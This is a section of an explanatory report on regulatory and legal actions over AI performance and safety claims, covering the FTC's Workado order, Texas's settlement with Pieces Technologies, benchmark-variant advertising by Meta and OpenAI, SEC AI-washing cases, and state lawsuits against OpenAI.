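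Workado had also said that it used many kinds of text, such as blog posts and Wikipedia articles, to make the tool suit ordinary customers. The FTC alleged that the model's training or fine-tuning had prepared it to classify only academic text effectively. According to the summary in the Federal Register (2025), the complaint alleged that the accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for it at the time.

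The FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The company may now make claims about how well its AI detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. It must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

The mismatch in this case was between academic text and the texts customers wanted to check, not between two versions of a model, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. A developer needs evidence about the product under the conditions it advertises, and a good score under other conditions may not be enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) considers the standard of evidence for AI performance claims still unsettled, but expects it to require information about the model's testing and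 training. A developer that could not identify the checkpoint behind a score would then have difficulty defending its claim.

### A hallucination rate of one in 100,000

A year earlier, the Texas attorney general had settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, over a similar kind of claim. Pieces sells software that summarises patient information and drafts clinical notes. At least four Texas hospitals had received it, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

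Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would need the definitions of "critical" and "severe" to tell the rates apart. The attorney general considered the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they may have violated the state's deceptive trade practices law.

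A company needs a lot of evidence to support a rate this low. If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent outputs is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs without finding a severe error. They would also have to recognise every such error, which is difficult in medical notes.

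The September 2024 settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise to the state. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, its main requirement is that Pieces clearly explain what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, although Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could rescind it on request after one year.

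Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. The settlement records this denial (Troutman Pepper, 2024), and the company said it was not a financial settlement (Healthcare Dive). No court decided whether the figures were true. As a precedent, the case mainly shows what a regulator may demand when a company advertises a technical metric.

### Whether a footnote is enough

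Neither settlement establishes whether a developer may advertise another variant's score if a note identifies the variant. A good example is Meta's advertisement for Llama 4 Maverick, which used the rating of an "experimental chat version" that customers could not get.

A claim can be deceptive even if every word is true. The FTC generally asks whether the claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. Meta had evidence for the literal statement, because the experimental version did receive that rating, but it offered none for the implied claim that the downloadable Maverick would perform similarly. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

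The claim looks vulnerable, mainly because Meta did not say that the model with the advertised rating was unavailable to customers. Meta could reasonably reply that it labelled the version, that it was addressing software developers who understand such labels, and that anyone could try the model before relying on it. But even Simon Willison missed the distinction between the two versions, and a reader who noticed the word "experimental" could have assumed that this version was the one on offer.

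The terms that Pieces accepted suggest what an adequate notice would look like. It would have to be clear and easy to see, and explain what the number measured. Applied to scores from another variant, the reasoning in the two settlements would probably lead to these results:

| How the developer presents the score | Likely assessment |
|---|---|
| Under the released model's name, without mentioning the variant | Deceptive if the two perform very differently |
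| With the variant's name, but without saying that customers cannot get it | Arguable, as with Llama 4 |
| With an explanation only in a distant footnote | Risky if the headline gives the wrong impression |
| With a notice beside the score that the variant is unavailable | Probably acceptable |

A regulator would find it difficult to challenge OpenAI's FrontierMath and ARC-AGI scores for the o3 preview on these grounds, because the text of the later launch post did not repeat them. The regulator would have to argue that OpenAI had a duty to correct the old figures.

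OpenAI advertised a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, from a test with the production safeguards off. This is a harder case. A security company that paid for Astra because of that score, and then found that the model refused to write exploits, would have a clearer loss than someone who downloaded Maverick for free. But the company's complaint would be much weaker if it had seen OpenAI's explanation of the restrictions before paying.

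### False claims to investors

Securities law can also be enforced against companies that use claims about AI to raise money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 but announced three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026).

Only one case included a settled penalty. The SEC accused GenesisAI, a start-up with a marketplace for AI models, of misleading investors about its revenue, valuation and customer demand. Its former chief executive agreed to pay a $50,000 civil penalty and repay another $50,000 plus interest. In a pending case, the SEC alleges that Cryptoaiml claimed its AI trading signals were 98% accurate when it had no genuine trading platform.

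These are accusations of plain fraud, which is very different from poorly labelling a real model's checkpoint. A benchmark score could still become a securities matter if a developer used it to attract investors and the difference was large enough to affect their decisions. This may become more relevant as large AI companies sell shares to the public. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed to do so in October 2026.

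### The FTC inquiry and the state lawsuits

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). An official said the inquiry was industry-wide and included METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. On 14 October, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are legal orders to produce evidence.

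Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the inquiry concerned potential violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Marketing materials could include benchmark tables, but the FTC has not said that it is examining benchmark claims or the model versions behind them.

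On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Infobae reports that the FTC had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI by 4 November. OpenAI said it would cooperate constructively.

Several states have sued OpenAI. In June 2026, Florida accused the company and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. It also alleges that they suppressed internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight states sued on 14 October, and Oregon followed on 17 November.

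Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that Oregon accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children. The state alleges that young users can easily bypass the teen version's safeguards, and that it did not alert parents when their children asked about suicide or self-harm. Oregon wants stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion in damages, equal to more than 2,000 maximum penalties under SB 53. OpenAI says it is working with experts on further safeguards and already offers parental controls and age-appropriate protections.

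The Oregon case concerns the safety of a product in use, and no particular test result is known to be in dispute. But if OpenAI relied on its published safety tests in its defence, the state could ask whether those tests used the same model and protections that teenagers had.
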